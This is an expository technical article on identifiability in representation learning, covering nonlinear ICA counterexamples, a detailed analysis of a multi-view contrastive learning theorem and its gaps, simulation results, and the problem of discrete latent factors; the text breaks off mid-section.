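# Identifiability theory and practice in representation learning: discrete factors, finite datasets and asymptotic guarantees

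## What identifiability promises about a learned representation

Representation learning trains a function, usually a neural network, to turn raw observations such as images into short lists of numbers that are easier to work with. Much of this work assumes that a few hidden variables vary from one observation to the next, and that a fixed process turns them into the observation. Identifiability theory is the study of when a learner can recover those variables. A typical theorem gives conditions on the process and the training objective under which every model that fits perfectly has found the same hidden variables, apart from listed ambiguities such as their order.

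Suppose a graphics program makes pictures of one object at a time. For each picture it picks a shape, a position, a hue and a rotation angle at random, then renders the result. These four quantities are the *latent factors*, written z = (z₁, z₂, z₃, z₄). The renderer is called the *mixing function* f because almost every pixel depends on several factors, and the picture is x = f(z). The learner receives only the pictures. It trains an *encoder* g, and the numbers g(x) are the *representation*. *Multi-View Causal Representation Learning with Partial Observability* (Yao, Xu and colleagues, 2023) makes the common assumption that f is a *diffeomorphism*, a smooth invertible map whose inverse is also smooth. Without invertibility, two different combinations of factors could give the same picture, and no encoder could tell them apart.

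Identifiability concerns the composite map h = g ∘ f from the true factors to the learned coordinates. Ideally h would be the identity, but no method can guarantee that, because the pictures don't determine whether hue should come before rotation or whether an angle should grow clockwise. The theorems therefore guarantee only that h belongs to some small class of harmless maps.

### An exact definition

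In statistics, a model is a family of distributions, one for each parameter value, and it is identifiable if different parameter values always give different distributions. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, illustrate this with a coin. If the only parameter is the probability of heads, infinitely many tosses determine it. A simulated coin could instead draw a number from a Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ and output heads when the number is zero or more. Its probability of heads depends only on μ/σ, so infinitely many pairs (μ, σ) fit any record of tosses equally well, however long.

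Parameters are the wrong thing to compare in a neural network, where swapping two neurons changes the parameters and leaves the function alone. The definition that Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning*, use compares representations instead. Let S be the set of all parameter values θ that minimise the *population loss*, the expected loss over the whole data distribution as opposed to the average over a finite sample. Choose a group H of transformations of the representation space. The representation is identifiable up to H if, for every θ and θ′ in S, some h in H satisfies

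g_θ = h ∘ g_θ′

on almost every observation. (Their full version also permits a bounded error, which gives near-identifiability.)

The word "every" makes this definition demanding. An encoder that recovers the factors is no evidence of identifiability if another encoder with the same loss scrambles them. The definition covers only the parameters in S, so it does not restrict an encoder whose loss is even slightly above the minimum.

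Nelson and colleagues call this property *statistical* identifiability because it concerns only whether trained models agree with each other. *Structural* identifiability requires every minimiser to recover the factors that generated the data, again up to a permitted transformation. The difference matters in practice because ten retrained copies of a network may agree perfectly on a representation that mixes hue with rotation.

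*Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (Gresele, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2021) defines identifiability for a class of candidate explanations of the data, each consisting of a mixing function and a distribution of factors. The class is identifiable if any two candidates that produce the same distribution of observations are equivalent. A model learned from infinite data is therefore equivalent to the true process, provided that the true process belongs to the class.

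### Three grades of recovery

How useful a guarantee is depends on which transformations it leaves open. The tightest guarantee in common use is recovery up to permutation and rescaling. One coordinate then carries hue, another carries rotation, and only their order, units and signs remain arbitrary. With nonlinear mixing, the guarantee has to allow more than rescaling. Gresele and colleagues explain that if hue and rotation are independent, any function of hue is also independent of any function of rotation, so independence cannot distinguish the original factors from these functions of them. Each coordinate may therefore be an invertible, possibly nonlinear, function of its factor. A representation in which each coordinate corresponds to one factor is called *disentangled*.

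Recovery up to a linear map is weaker. Each coordinate may be a weighted sum of position, hue and rotation, so a single coordinate has no meaning by itself, although a linear regression on a few labelled pictures can still extract the hue. Nelson and colleagues recast a 2021 result by Roeder and co-authors in this form. For classifiers and for language models that predict the next token, perfect optimisation on infinite data gives the same penultimate-layer representation every time, up to an unknown linear map. This result concerns agreement between training runs and does not require hidden factors.

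*Block-identifiability* applies to a group of factors. Yao and colleagues define an encoder's output ĉ as block-identifying a group c if ĉ = h(c) for some smooth invertible function h. The output then contains all the information about the group and none about anything else. If the group is position and hue, the learned coordinates can be any smooth invertible function of the two. They can therefore mix position and hue, but they must not change when the object rotates. When each block contains a single factor, this reduces to the disentangled case.

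A linear guarantee and a block guarantee are hard to rank. Under a linear guarantee, the representation may mix all the factors, but a linear regression can undo the mixing. This suits a user who wants to read off an angle with little labelled data. A block guarantee allows almost any transformation of the factors within a block but excludes factors from outside it, which suits a user who wants to discard the background.

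### Why independent factors are not enough

Linear independent component analysis (ICA) is the oldest setting where the identifiability question has a full answer. It assumes that x = Az, where A is an unknown invertible matrix and the factors z are statistically independent. If at most one factor is Gaussian, the distribution of x determines the factors up to permutation and rescaling. *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* (2026) explains the Gaussian exception by symmetry. A standard Gaussian vector has the same distribution after any rotation, so the rotation cannot be detected from the data. Hyvärinen and colleagues also point out that a centred Gaussian in n variables is fixed by its covariances, which are roughly n²/2 numbers and therefore too few to determine the n² unknown entries of A.

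Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen showed in 1999 that non-Gaussian factors, which make the linear case identifiable, are not enough in the nonlinear case. One of their constructions, a rotation whose angle depends on the radius, is easy to work through by hand when the factors are Gaussian.

Take two independent factors, hue z₁ and rotation z₂, each measured on a scale that makes it a standard Gaussian. Write r for the distance of the point z = (z₁, z₂) from the origin, and define a twist

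m(z) = R(α(r)) z, with α(r) = (π/2) r²,

where R(α) turns the plane through the angle α. Points near the origin hardly move. A point at distance 1 makes a quarter turn, and a point at distance √2 makes a half turn.

The twist moves each point along a circle centered at the origin, so r does not change, and neither does the Gaussian density, which depends only on r. The twist also preserves area, because in polar coordinates it sends (r, φ) to (r, φ + α(r)), a shear with Jacobian determinant 1 that leaves the area element r dr dφ unchanged. Since density and area are both preserved, m(z) has exactly the same distribution as z, a standard Gaussian with two independent coordinates. The twist is also invertible, since rotating each circle back by α(r) undoes it.

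If the rotation factor stays at z₂ = 0 while the hue rises from 0, the twisted coordinates are about (0.46, 0.19) at z₁ = 0.5, (0, 1) at z₁ = 1 and (−1.41, 0) at z₁ = 1.41. Both coordinates change even though only the hue does, and the first coordinate returns to 0 at z₁ = 1 while the hue keeps rising. No permutation, rescaling or linear map turns these coordinates back into hue and rotation.

An encoder that outputs m(z) still fits the pictures as well as one that outputs z. When it is paired with the renderer f ∘ m⁻¹, the two reconstruct every picture and generate the same distribution of pictures from independent Gaussian factors. An objective that depends only on the fit to the pictures and the distribution of the representation therefore has the same value for both encoders.

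The factors need not be Gaussian. Gresele and colleagues describe a version for any smooth distribution of independent factors, which maps each factor to a Gaussian through its own cumulative distribution function, rotates the result, and maps it back. For uniform factors, Buchholz, Besserve and Schölkopf (2022), in *Function Classes for Identifiable Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis*, give a form of the twist that acts only inside a ball and leaves points near the edge of the factor range fixed. Knowing the renderer exactly near the edges would therefore not remove the ambiguity.

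Counterexamples of this kind have shown published theorems to be false. Wang and Jordan claimed in 2021 that a representation is identifiable up to permutation and coordinate-wise maps if its range is bounded and box-shaped, meaning that the values each coordinate can take don't depend on the others. In *On Pitfalls of Identifiability in Unsupervised Learning*, Ghosh, Gresele and colleagues (2022) took two uniform factors on a square and twisted the points inside a disc. The twisted factors fill the same square, so they meet every condition of the theorem but violate its conclusion. Wang and Jordan added an assumption in a revised version, but Ghosh and colleagues found it unclear what this assumption means for the process that generates the data.

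A second construction, due to Darmois in the early 1950s, is in a way more damaging. Hyvärinen and colleagues describe it for two observed variables. It takes almost any function of the data as the first coordinate and replaces a second variable with its conditional cumulative probability given that coordinate. The resulting second coordinate is always independent of the first. Almost any function of an image can therefore be made to look like an independent component.

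Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) applied the argument to deep learning in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*. They proved that for two or more independent factors with a density, infinitely many invertible maps preserve the distribution of the factors while making every new coordinate depend on every old one almost everywhere. A representation that is disentangled with respect to one set of factors is therefore fully entangled with respect to another set that fits the data equally well. More data cannot resolve this ambiguity, as *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) makes explicit.

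The theorem covers arbitrary data-generating processes. Real ones may have structure that a network's architecture happens to suit, as Locatello and colleagues acknowledge, but their experiments give little reason to rely on this. They trained more than 12,000 models with six methods on seven data sets, and found that the random seed and the hyperparameters seemed to matter more than the choice of method. They also found no way to pick out the well-disentangled models without labels.

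### What restores uniqueness

Every positive result adds structure that the twist would disturb. For example, if the pictures are frames of a video and the factors evolve independently, the hue in one frame is independent of the rotation in any other. Twisted coordinates generally lack this independence across frames. Hyvärinen and colleagues review proofs that sufficiently strong temporal dependence, together with a form of non-Gaussianity, restores recovery up to a monotonic function of each factor. Observed labels that change the distributions of the factors, such as a class or an environment, can serve a similar purpose.

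Paired observations are the route to identifiability that matters most in what follows. A *view* is one of several observations generated from overlapping latent factors. For example, a learner might receive two pictures of an object with the same hue but different rotations, with the encoder required to output the same number for both. A twisted coordinate changes with the rotation, so it violates this requirement. The factors that a set of views shares are its *content*, and the rest are its *style*. Yao and colleagues prove that contrastive learning, which pulls paired views together while spreading the representations out, block-identifies the content.

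Interventions provide a different contrast, between data gathered before and after someone changes the mechanism behind a factor. In *From Identifiable Causal Representations to Controllable Counterfactual Generation*, Komanduri, Wu and colleagues (2023) distinguish perfect interventions, which cut a factor off from its causes, from imperfect ones, which change the mechanism but leave the factor dependent on its causes. Both matter when the factors influence one another, as they may in any realistic scene.

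Another approach is to restrict the mixing function rather than the data. Buchholz and colleagues proved that conformal maps, which preserve angles locally, make the factors identifiable in three or more dimensions up to shifts, sign changes, a common rescaling and a permutation. The result requires mild conditions on the factors, including that at most one is Gaussian. Requiring the mixing function to preserve volume is too weak, as the example above suggests, since the twist preserves area. Gresele and colleagues proposed a condition of intermediate strength, that the factors move the observation in mutually orthogonal directions. Buchholz and colleagues established only a local form of identifiability for that class. *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* (2022) relies on sparsity instead, using the pattern of which factors affect which observed variables to exclude rotations.

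These are all assumptions about how the data arose, and some are hard to check. Nelson and colleagues note that a well-known theorem on contrastive learning requires the variation between paired views to be isotropic in factor space, which nobody can verify without already knowing the true factors.

### Test images and scores

Experiments on identifiability need data whose factors are known, so researchers mostly work with rendered or carefully controlled images. Yao and colleagues use all four of the image sets that recur in this literature.

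| Image set | Pictures | Latent factors |
|---|---|---|
| MPI3D | Real-world images of objects; the "complex" version has complicated shapes | Mutually independent, all discretised |
| 3DIdent | Renderings of a teapot | Ten, continuous and mutually independent: positions, rotations and hues of the object and its lighting and background |
| Causal3DIdent | As 3DIdent, with several classes of object | Adds a discrete shape factor and causal links between factors |
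| Multimodal3DIdent | As Causal3DIdent, with a text description of each picture | Turns the object's position into categories; adds factors of the text alone, such as phrasing |

Two scores summarise most results. R² is the share of a factor's variance that a regression can predict from the representation. MCC, the mean correlation coefficient, is the average correlation between factors and coordinates after the best one-to-one matching. The two scores suit different grades of recovery. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (2026) documents systematic errors when researchers use a score outside the class of transformations it fits.

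### Where the theorems and the experiments part

In an appendix, Yao and colleagues describe three gaps between their theorems and their experiments.

The theorems assume continuous latent factors, but object shape is discrete in Causal3DIdent, and both shape and position are discrete in Multimodal3DIdent. There is no smooth path from a teapot to a hare, and a density over shapes has no obvious meaning.

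The theorems also assume that paired views agree exactly on the factors they share. To build a pair, Yao and colleagues draw new values for some factors and keep the others, then search the existing images for the one whose factors are closest. A finite collection rarely contains an exact match. In one of their examples, the hue differed slightly between views when it should have stayed the same. They suspect that such mismatches hurt the recovery of some content factors, including object hue.

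The guarantees hold for the global minimum of the population loss, which a learner can reach only with infinite data. The loss also includes an entropy term, which spreads representations out so that no information is lost, and this term has no closed form. Yao and colleagues approximate it by contrasting each observation with a finite number of others or by pushing a cross-correlation matrix towards the identity. They consider convergence to the global minimum almost impossible under these conditions.

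## One theorem in detail and where its assumptions are used

Theorem 3.2 of Yao and colleagues is a good example because its proof is short and uses each assumption at a specific step. It concerns several instruments that observe the same thing, each missing part of it. For example, an X-ray may show a patient's broken bone, an MRI scan the effect on nearby tissue, and a blood sample an ongoing infection.

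There are N latent factors z = (z₁, …, z_N), and view k depends on a subset S_k of them through its own mixing function, x_k = f_k(z_{S_k}). The content C of a set of views is the intersection of their subsets S_k, so a factor can be content for one set of views and style for another.

### What the theorem states

The theorem makes four assumptions:

- The factors range over an open, simply connected region of N-dimensional space. In an open region every point has some room around it in all directions. In a simply connected one every loop can shrink to a point, which rules out a ring.
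- The factors have a smooth joint density that is positive almost everywhere. They may depend on one another, causally or otherwise.
- Each mixing function f_k is a diffeomorphism.
- The learner knows |C|, the number of content factors.

The theorem also requires all the views to come from a single draw of z, so the factors they share have exactly the same values in each view. This requirement is easy to overlook because it is implicit in the notation.

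For each view there is a smooth encoder g_k that outputs |C| numbers between 0 and 1, a point in the open unit cube. The loss for a set of encoders is

L = Σ_{k<k′} E‖g_k(x_k) − g_k′(x_k′)‖ − Σ_k H(g_k(x_k)).

The first sum is the alignment term, the expected distance between the representations of each pair of views. H in the second sum is the differential entropy, H(u) = −E[log p(u)] for a variable u with density p. It is zero for the uniform distribution on the unit cube and negative for every other distribution there. A variable that is uniform over half the cube has entropy −log 2, about −0.69, and one confined to a surface or to a few points has entropy minus infinity. Subtracting H therefore penalises any encoder whose outputs are spread unevenly over the cube.

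According to the theorem, if a set of encoders minimises L, then each encoder block-identifies the content, meaning that g_k(x_k) = h_k(z_C) for some smooth invertible function h_k.

### Which factors each set of views recovers

Yao and colleagues illustrate the theorem with six factors and four views:

x₁ = f₁(z₁, z₂, z₃, z₄, z₅)
x₂ = f₂(z₁, z₂, z₃, z₅, z₆)
x₃ = f₃(z₁, z₂, z₃, z₄, z₆)
x₄ = f₄(z₁, z₂, z₄, z₅, z₆)

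Each view lacks exactly one factor: x₁ lacks z₆, x₂ lacks z₄, x₃ lacks z₅ and x₄ lacks z₃. The content of a set of views is the factors that all of them contain.

| Views used together | Factors recovered as one block |
|---|---|
| x₁, x₂ | z₁, z₂, z₃, z₅ |
| x₁, x₃ | z₁, z₂, z₃, z₄ |
| x₁, x₄ | z₁, z₂, z₄, z₅ |
| x₂, x₃ | z₁, z₂, z₃, z₆ |
| x₂, x₄ | z₁, z₂, z₅, z₆ |
| x₃, x₄ | z₁, z₂, z₄, z₆ |
| x₁, x₂, x₃ | z₁, z₂, z₃ |
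| x₁, x₂, x₄ | z₁, z₂, z₅ |
| x₁, x₃, x₄ | z₁, z₂, z₄ |
| x₂, x₃, x₄ | z₁, z₂, z₆ |
| all four | z₁, z₂ |

Adding views shrinks the block, which gives a finer representation. It never separates z₁ from z₂, because every view contains both, and the encoders for all four views may return any smooth invertible function of the two.

Combining blocks allows some further separation. Two learned representations can serve as a new pair of views, and applying the theorem to them recovers the intersection of their blocks. Yao and colleagues also show how to recover the factors that are in one block but not the other, provided that these are independent of the shared factors. If all six factors are independent, comparing the block (z₁, z₂, z₃) with (z₁, z₂) isolates z₃, and similar comparisons isolate z₄, z₅ and z₆. This rule does not apply if z₁ influences z₃.

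### An encoder with zero loss exists

The alignment term is never negative and the entropy on the unit cube is never positive, so the loss cannot fall below zero. The proof begins by constructing encoders whose loss is zero.

The encoder for view k inverts f_k and keeps only the content factors. It then applies the Darmois construction, which appeared earlier as a source of spurious solutions, to replace each content factor with its cumulative probability given the factors before it. The outputs are independent and uniform, whatever the dependence between the factors, so the entropy is zero. Since every view has the same content, all the encoders return the same point and the alignment term is zero too.

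This step uses the invertibility of the mixing functions. If the object hides a lamp in one view, no function of that view returns the lamp's position, and the construction fails. The step also uses the exact match between views. If the hue differs slightly within a pair, these encoders disagree slightly and their loss is above zero. Finally, it requires the content to have a density. A discrete factor such as shape would confine the outputs to a set of zero volume and make their entropy minus infinity.

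The theorem also requires the number of encoder outputs to equal the number of content factors. If there is one output too many, a smooth function of the content alone covers only a surface of zero volume inside the cube, so its loss is infinite. Every encoder with a finite loss must therefore depend partly on style and be somewhat misaligned. With one output too few, zero loss is still possible, but the encoder has to discard part of the content, and the theorem does not determine which part.

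### Every minimiser is invariant and uniform

Since the minimum is zero and no term of the loss can be negative, each term is zero at the minimum. A zero alignment term means the encoders agree with probability one, which Yao and colleagues call invariance. A zero entropy term means every encoder's output is uniform on the cube.

This step requires the global minimum of the population loss. An encoder with a loss of 0.01 has an average disagreement of at most 0.01 and an entropy of at least −0.01. These bounds don't guarantee that the views agree on any particular observation, and the rest of the proof requires exact agreement.

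### Invariance excludes style

Yao and colleagues adapt a two-view argument from *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style* (von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues, 2021). In the example with all four views, the content is z₁ and z₂. If the encoder for x₁ depends on the style factor z₄, then at some setting of the factors its output changes steadily in one direction as z₄ moves through a small interval. The output of the encoder for x₂ stays constant, because x₂ does not contain z₄. The two outputs can therefore agree for at most one value of z₄ in the interval.

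At any other value in the interval, the two encoders' outputs differ, and by continuity they also differ throughout an open region of nearby settings of the six factors. The density is positive almost everywhere, so this region has positive probability, which contradicts invariance. The encoder for x₁ therefore cannot depend on z₄, and the same argument rules out dependence on every other style factor.

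This argument fails without the positive density. Suppose z₄ always equals 2z₁. The region of disagreement then has probability zero, and the encoder for x₁ can compute an output from z₄ while the encoder for x₂ computes the same output from z₁. The argument still holds under weaker dependence. In Causal3DIdent, for example, the hue of a hare tends to follow the hues of the background and the spotlight, but it still varies around them.

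The published proof uses partial derivatives, although continuity is enough. If two continuous functions agree with probability one under a density that gives every open region positive probability, they agree everywhere. A function that agrees everywhere with a function that doesn't take z₄ as an input cannot depend on z₄. The kinks in ordinary neural networks therefore don't affect the exclusion of style, though they can undermine invertibility.

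### Uniformity does not quite give invertibility

At this point each encoder's output, h_k(z_C), is a smooth function of the content alone and is uniformly distributed on the cube. It remains to show that h_k loses no information about the content. Yao and colleagues cite Proposition 5 of *Contrastive Learning Inverts the Data Generating Process* (Zimmermann, Sharma and colleagues, 2021). By this proposition, a differentiable map between simply connected spaces without boundary is a bijection if the densities before and after the map are finite and nowhere zero.

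The first of the proof's two parts shows that the Jacobian determinant, the factor by which the map scales volume near a point, is never zero. If it were zero somewhere, the map would squeeze a region of positive probability into almost no volume, and the output density would be infinite there. The output density is uniform and therefore finite, so the determinant is nonzero everywhere and the map is invertible near each point. This step requires the content density to be positive everywhere, which is slightly stronger than the "almost everywhere" of Theorem 3.2. Where the content density is zero, the determinant can be zero without making the output density infinite.

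The second part uses a theorem of Hadamard to go from local to global invertibility. *On Hadamard's global inverse function theorem (On global inversion of homogeneous maps)* (2013) gives a version in which a continuously differentiable map from n-dimensional space to itself is a diffeomorphism exactly when its Jacobian determinant never vanishes and its output goes to infinity whenever its input does. For general spaces, the corresponding condition is that the map is *proper*, meaning that the preimage of every compact set is compact. Zimmermann and colleagues derive properness from continuity, which is correct on a sphere because it is compact, but fails on an open cube.

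*On the Value of Cross-Modal Misalignment in Multimodal Representation Learning* (2025) points out that a smooth map with a uniform output need not be globally invertible, and gives a counterexample on the unit square. The idea is to wrap the square more than once around a disc and then flatten the disc back into a square. For two turns, one can take

(u₁, u₂) ↦ √u₁ · (cos 4πu₂, sin 4πu₂).

This map stretches area by the constant factor 2π and covers the disc twice, so a uniform point in the square becomes a uniform point in the disc. A second smooth map, which shrinks area by the constant factor π, takes the disc back to the square. The combined map is smooth, has Jacobian determinant 2 everywhere, and produces a uniform output, but it sends (0.25, 0.1) and (0.25, 0.6) to the same point.

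This double wrapping gives a counterexample to Theorem 3.2. Suppose the content is two factors, uniform on the square, and every encoder inverts its mixing function, keeps the content and applies the double wrapping. The encoders all give the same output, which is uniform, so the loss is zero. They are therefore global minimisers, but they do not block-identify the content. With more than two content factors, the wrapping can act on two of them and leave the others unchanged. If the content is not uniform, a Darmois map can first make it uniform. The theorem as stated therefore fails for blocks of two or more factors, which include every block in the four-view example.

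*On the Value of Cross-Modal Misalignment in Multimodal Representation Learning* shows that requiring h_k to be proper repairs the step. This means that as content approaches the edge of its range, the outputs must approach the edge of the cube. The double wrapping violates this condition because its outputs stay well inside the disc as u₂ approaches 0. The loss does not enforce the condition. A block with a single factor does not need it if the density is positive everywhere, because a smooth function whose slope is never zero on an interval either always rises or always falls there.

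The double wrapping still keeps style out and nearby content values apart. It fails only in that two distant content values produce the same output, so the output does not determine which one produced it.

The theorem also requires smoothness, even for one factor. Zimmermann and colleagues warn that counterexamples appear as soon as differentiability fails at a single point, and that large ReLU networks, which compute functions with kinks, most likely violate this assumption. For example, take a factor u that is uniform between 0 and 1. Let the output equal u when u is below 1/3 or above 2/3. In between, let the output climb from 1/3 to 2/3, fall back to 1/3 and climb to 2/3 again, at three times the slope. The output is still uniform, but each value between 1/3 and 2/3 now comes from three different values of u. A small ReLU network can compute this function exactly.

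The shape of the factor space also matters because the unit cube has no hole, so no smooth invertible map with a smooth inverse can carry a ring-shaped region onto it. An angle that runs through a full circle causes the same problem. Any smooth function from the circle to an interval has zero slope where it reaches its highest value, so its outputs concentrate near that value. 3DIdent avoids the problem by limiting each rotation angle to half a turn.

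### When the content size is unknown

|C| is the number of factors the views share, which few users of real data know. Requiring it also means that training takes a lot of compute, because each set of views has its own content size and needs its own encoders. The eleven sets in the example need 28 networks.

A second result of Yao and colleagues, Theorem 3.8, removes both burdens in theory. It uses one encoder per view, with as many outputs as the view has factors. For each set of views, a binary mask picks out the shared outputs. For x₁ in the pair (x₁, x₂), one correct mask is (1, 1, 1, 0, 1), which drops z₄. The theorem applies to the solutions that minimise the loss and, among those, have masks that keep the most outputs. The learner no longer needs to know the content size, but it still needs to know the number of factors behind each view.

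A uniform representation has independent coordinates, so it cannot separate dependent factors. The theorem therefore measures entropy after applying an auxiliary map, which lets the representation itself keep the dependence. The theorem's invertibility proof again relies on Proposition 5.

Yao and colleagues describe the search for masks as highly non-convex and say that practitioners usually treat the content size as a hyperparameter. The problem also arises when learning from interventions instead of views, and *Block Disentanglement in CRL* (2026) lists unknown latent dimensionality among the cases that identifiability theory has yet to cover.

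### The assumptions and their practical counterparts

| Assumption | Where the proof uses it | What practice offers |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth density, positive almost everywhere | Constructing a uniform encoder; giving disagreement a positive probability; keeping the Jacobian determinant away from zero | Discrete factors, such as shape |
| Open, simply connected factor space | Moving one factor while the others stay fixed; passing from local to global invertibility | Angles that wrap around, unless the designer limits their range |
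| Diffeomorphic mixing functions | Reading the content off each view | Occlusion and symmetry hide factors. 3DIdent uses a teapot without rotational symmetry and gives object, spotlight and ground different colour saturations |
| Shared factors with identical values | Reaching zero alignment | The nearest match in a finite set of images |
| Known content size | Fixing the dimension of the cube | A guess, such as the eight outputs in the experiments on Causal3DIdent |
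| Smooth encoders | Ruling out folds | ReLU and leaky ReLU networks, which have kinks |
| Global minimum of the population loss | Exact invariance and exact uniformity | Finite data and an approximate entropy term |
| Proper map from content to output (absent from the theorem) | Passing from local to global invertibility | No term in the loss enforces it |

The two halves of block-identifiability require different assumptions. Excluding style requires exact agreement between views and a density with full support. Retaining all the content also requires smooth encoders, the right number of outputs and properness. A representation can therefore exclude style but lose some of the content.

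### Where the theorem came from

This line of work begins with two 2021 papers. Both build on Wang and Isola's finding that, as the number of negative examples grows, InfoNCE tends to the sum of an alignment term and a term that rewards uniform representations. Zimmermann and colleagues assumed that the factors are uniform on a hypersphere and that the partner of each observation follows a von Mises–Fisher distribution, the counterpart of a Gaussian on a sphere. Under these assumptions every minimiser recovers the factors up to a rotation or reflection and a common scale. Von Kügelgen and colleagues dropped these distributional assumptions and allowed the factors to depend on one another, but reached a weaker conclusion, block-identifiability of the content shared by two views. In their model both views contain every factor and use the same mixing function, and each style factor has some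 chance of changing between views. *Identifiability Results for Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2023), by Daunhawer and colleagues, extended this to two modalities with separate mixing functions, such as images and text. Yao and colleagues then allowed any number of views, each of which may depend on only some of the factors. Von Kügelgen and colleagues took their invertibility step from Zimmermann and colleagues, and *Content-Style Identification via Differential Independence* (2026) still relies on Proposition 5 to show that its learned generator is a bijection.

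### A simulation built to match the theorem

Yao and colleagues tested the theorem on synthetic data from the four-view example. They drew the six factors from a Gaussian distribution and passed them through a separate mixing function for each view. Each mixing function was a three-layer network with random, untrained weights, invertible by design. They trained seven-layer encoders using InfoNCE with Euclidean distance for 100,000 iterations with batches of 4,096, or about 410 million training examples. They then used kernel ridge regression to predict each true factor from the learned representation. They ran the experiment with three random seeds.

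When the factors are independent, the results match the table of blocks. For every set of views, R² is close to 1 for the content factors and close to 0 for the style factors.

R² is harder to interpret when the factors are dependent, because content then predicts style. A high R² for a style factor could mean that the encoder encodes style, or only that the factor correlates with content. Von Kügelgen and colleagues saw this in an earlier simulation with five content and five style factors. Across four settings, R² for content stayed between 0.98 and 1.00. R² for style was 0.07 when all factors were independent and rose to 0.80 when content influenced style.

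Yao and colleagues added a baseline that helps distinguish the two explanations. They used linear regression to predict the four style factors from the true values of z₁ and z₂, and obtained R² values of 0.32, 0.65, 0.58 and 0.71. The representation learned from all four views gave very similar values. It seems to contain about as much information about style as the content itself does, which is what the theorem predicts.

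They also report MCC and read its high values as a sign that single coordinates match single factors, which is stronger than block-identifiability. The scores give little support for this. For all four views and independent factors, the MCC is 0.786. An encoder that recovered two independent factors of equal variance but rotated them by an arbitrary angle would have an MCC between 0.71 and 1, with an average of about 0.90.

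The simulation is good evidence for the theorem because almost every assumption in the table holds by construction. The factors are continuous and every combination of them can occur. All the views come from one draw of z, so the shared values match exactly, and the experimenters know the content size. Only the smoothness assumption does not strictly hold, because the mixing functions and the encoders use leaky ReLU units and so are not differentiable everywhere.

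The experiment shows that with six factors and this much data, training comes close enough to the minimum in the theorem, even though InfoNCE only approximates the theorem's loss and gradient descent is not guaranteed to minimise it. Training also does not seem to find the minimisers that lose content. In the uniform example above, the double wrapping would cut the R² of the second factor to 0.25, so the experiment's scores near 1 rule out anything like it. The theorem does not explain why training avoids such solutions.

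The simulation provides little evidence about images because it omits the difficulties they bring. A random three-layer network produces no occlusion, and a synthetic data generator can supply as many exactly matched views as training requires. When Yao and colleagues instead trained encoders on the rendered images of Causal3DIdent, the representation predicted the object's class perfectly but several of the continuous content factors poorly.

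## Discrete factors in a theory of continuous ones

Those image encoders recovered object class perfectly, but Theorem 3.2 doesn't cover this result because class is discrete. How much this matters depends on whether the views share the class.

### What a factor with few values takes away

Suppose a picture depends on a shape, which takes K values, and on continuous factors such as hue and rotation. The shape has no density, so the Darmois construction no longer gives a uniform output. The proof also can't take a derivative with respect to the shape, because the shape can't change by a small amount. Finally, the step from local to global invertibility assumes a connected latent space, but the latent space now consists of K copies of the continuous space with no path between them.

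The lack of a continuous path between values of a discrete factor creates a new ambiguity. Suppose the views share shape and hue, and hue is uniform between 0 and 1. A learned coordinate could equal the hue for teapots and one minus the hue for hares. This coordinate is uniform, smooth within each shape and identical in every view. The direction could not reverse like this across a continuous factor such as size. If a coordinate rose with hue for small objects and fell with hue for large ones, at some size in between it would take the same value at both ends of the hue range, and invertibility would fail there. When teapots and hares are equally common, even the most flexible regression of hue on the first coordinate alone has an R² of zero, although that coordinate determines the hue of any object whose shape is known.

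Discrete style factors cause much less difficulty than discrete content factors, which are the serious problem. Suppose the first view's encoder gives different outputs for a teapot and a hare, and the second view does not contain the shape. The second encoder would then have to match both outputs. If both shapes have positive probability at every value of the other factors, the encoders' outputs disagree with positive probability, which perfect alignment rules out. This argument compares two values directly, so it needs no derivative.

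### The loss with seven classes

In the simplest case, the class is the only content. The calculation below is an illustration and does not come from a published paper.

Take seven equally likely classes and two views. Each view also has its own continuous style, and the two styles are independent of each other and of the class. There is one content factor, so each encoder outputs one number between 0 and 1, and the loss of Theorem 3.2 is

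L = E|g₁(x₁) − g₂(x₂)| − H(g₁(x₁)) − H(g₂(x₂)).

If two encoders agree with probability one, their outputs must be constant within each class. Within a class, the first output depends only on the first style and the second only on the second style, so the outputs are independent, and independent variables can be equal with probability one only if both are constant. Each encoder therefore outputs at most seven distinct numbers, so the differential entropy of its output is minus infinity and its loss is infinite.

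Now number the classes d = 0, …, 6 and let each encoder use its style to spread every class over a seventh of the interval:

g_k = (d + u_k)/7,

where u_k is the style of view k, converted to a uniform variable by its cumulative distribution function. Each output is uniform on the whole interval, so both entropies are zero. The two outputs always lie in the same seventh and differ by |u₁ − u₂|/7. The average distance between two independent uniform variables is 1/3, so the loss is 1/21, or about 0.048.

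For intermediate encoders, where each class occupies an interval of width w ≤ 1/7, the loss is w/3 − 2 log(7w), which rises steeply as w shrinks and style disappears.

| Width of each class | Alignment term | Entropy of each output | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/7 | 0.048 | 0 | 0.048 |
| 1/14 | 0.024 | −0.69 | 1.41 |
| 1/70 | 0.005 | −2.30 | 4.61 |
| 1/700 | 0.0005 | −4.61 | 9.21 |
| 0 (class only) | 0 | −∞ | ∞ |

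The encoder in the top row is not quite optimal, because bunching the outputs slightly towards the middle of each seventh lowers the loss by about 0.0001. But every encoder with a finite loss depends on style, so every minimiser does too. An encoder that outputs only the class, as block-identifiability requires, has an infinite loss.

In the top row, only half of the guarantee holds. The representation contains all the content, because the seventh in which an output falls gives the class. But it also contains style, because the position within that seventh gives the style variable u_k exactly. This does not contradict Theorem 3.2, which assumes that the content has a density, but it shows that we cannot ignore that assumption when applying the theorem's conclusion to classes.

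The theorem still fails when the views share continuous content as well as the class. Suppose they share shape and hue. If the shape counts as a factor, each encoder has two outputs, and an encoder that uses only shape and hue traces seven curves in the unit square. The curves have no area, so the loss is infinite and every minimiser again depends on style. If only the hue counts, each encoder has one output, and it can retain both factors at zero loss by giving each shape a seventh of the interval and spreading the hue within it. But an encoder that outputs the cumulative probability of the hue and ignores the shape also has zero loss, so a minimiser can lose the shape.

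### Why training recovers the class anyway

The losses people train with behave differently. With InfoNCE, the encoder has to pick an observation's true partner out of N candidates, and the loss is the average negative log-probability it gives to the true partner. With 128 candidates, an encoder that gives each one equal probability has a loss of log 128, or about 4.85.

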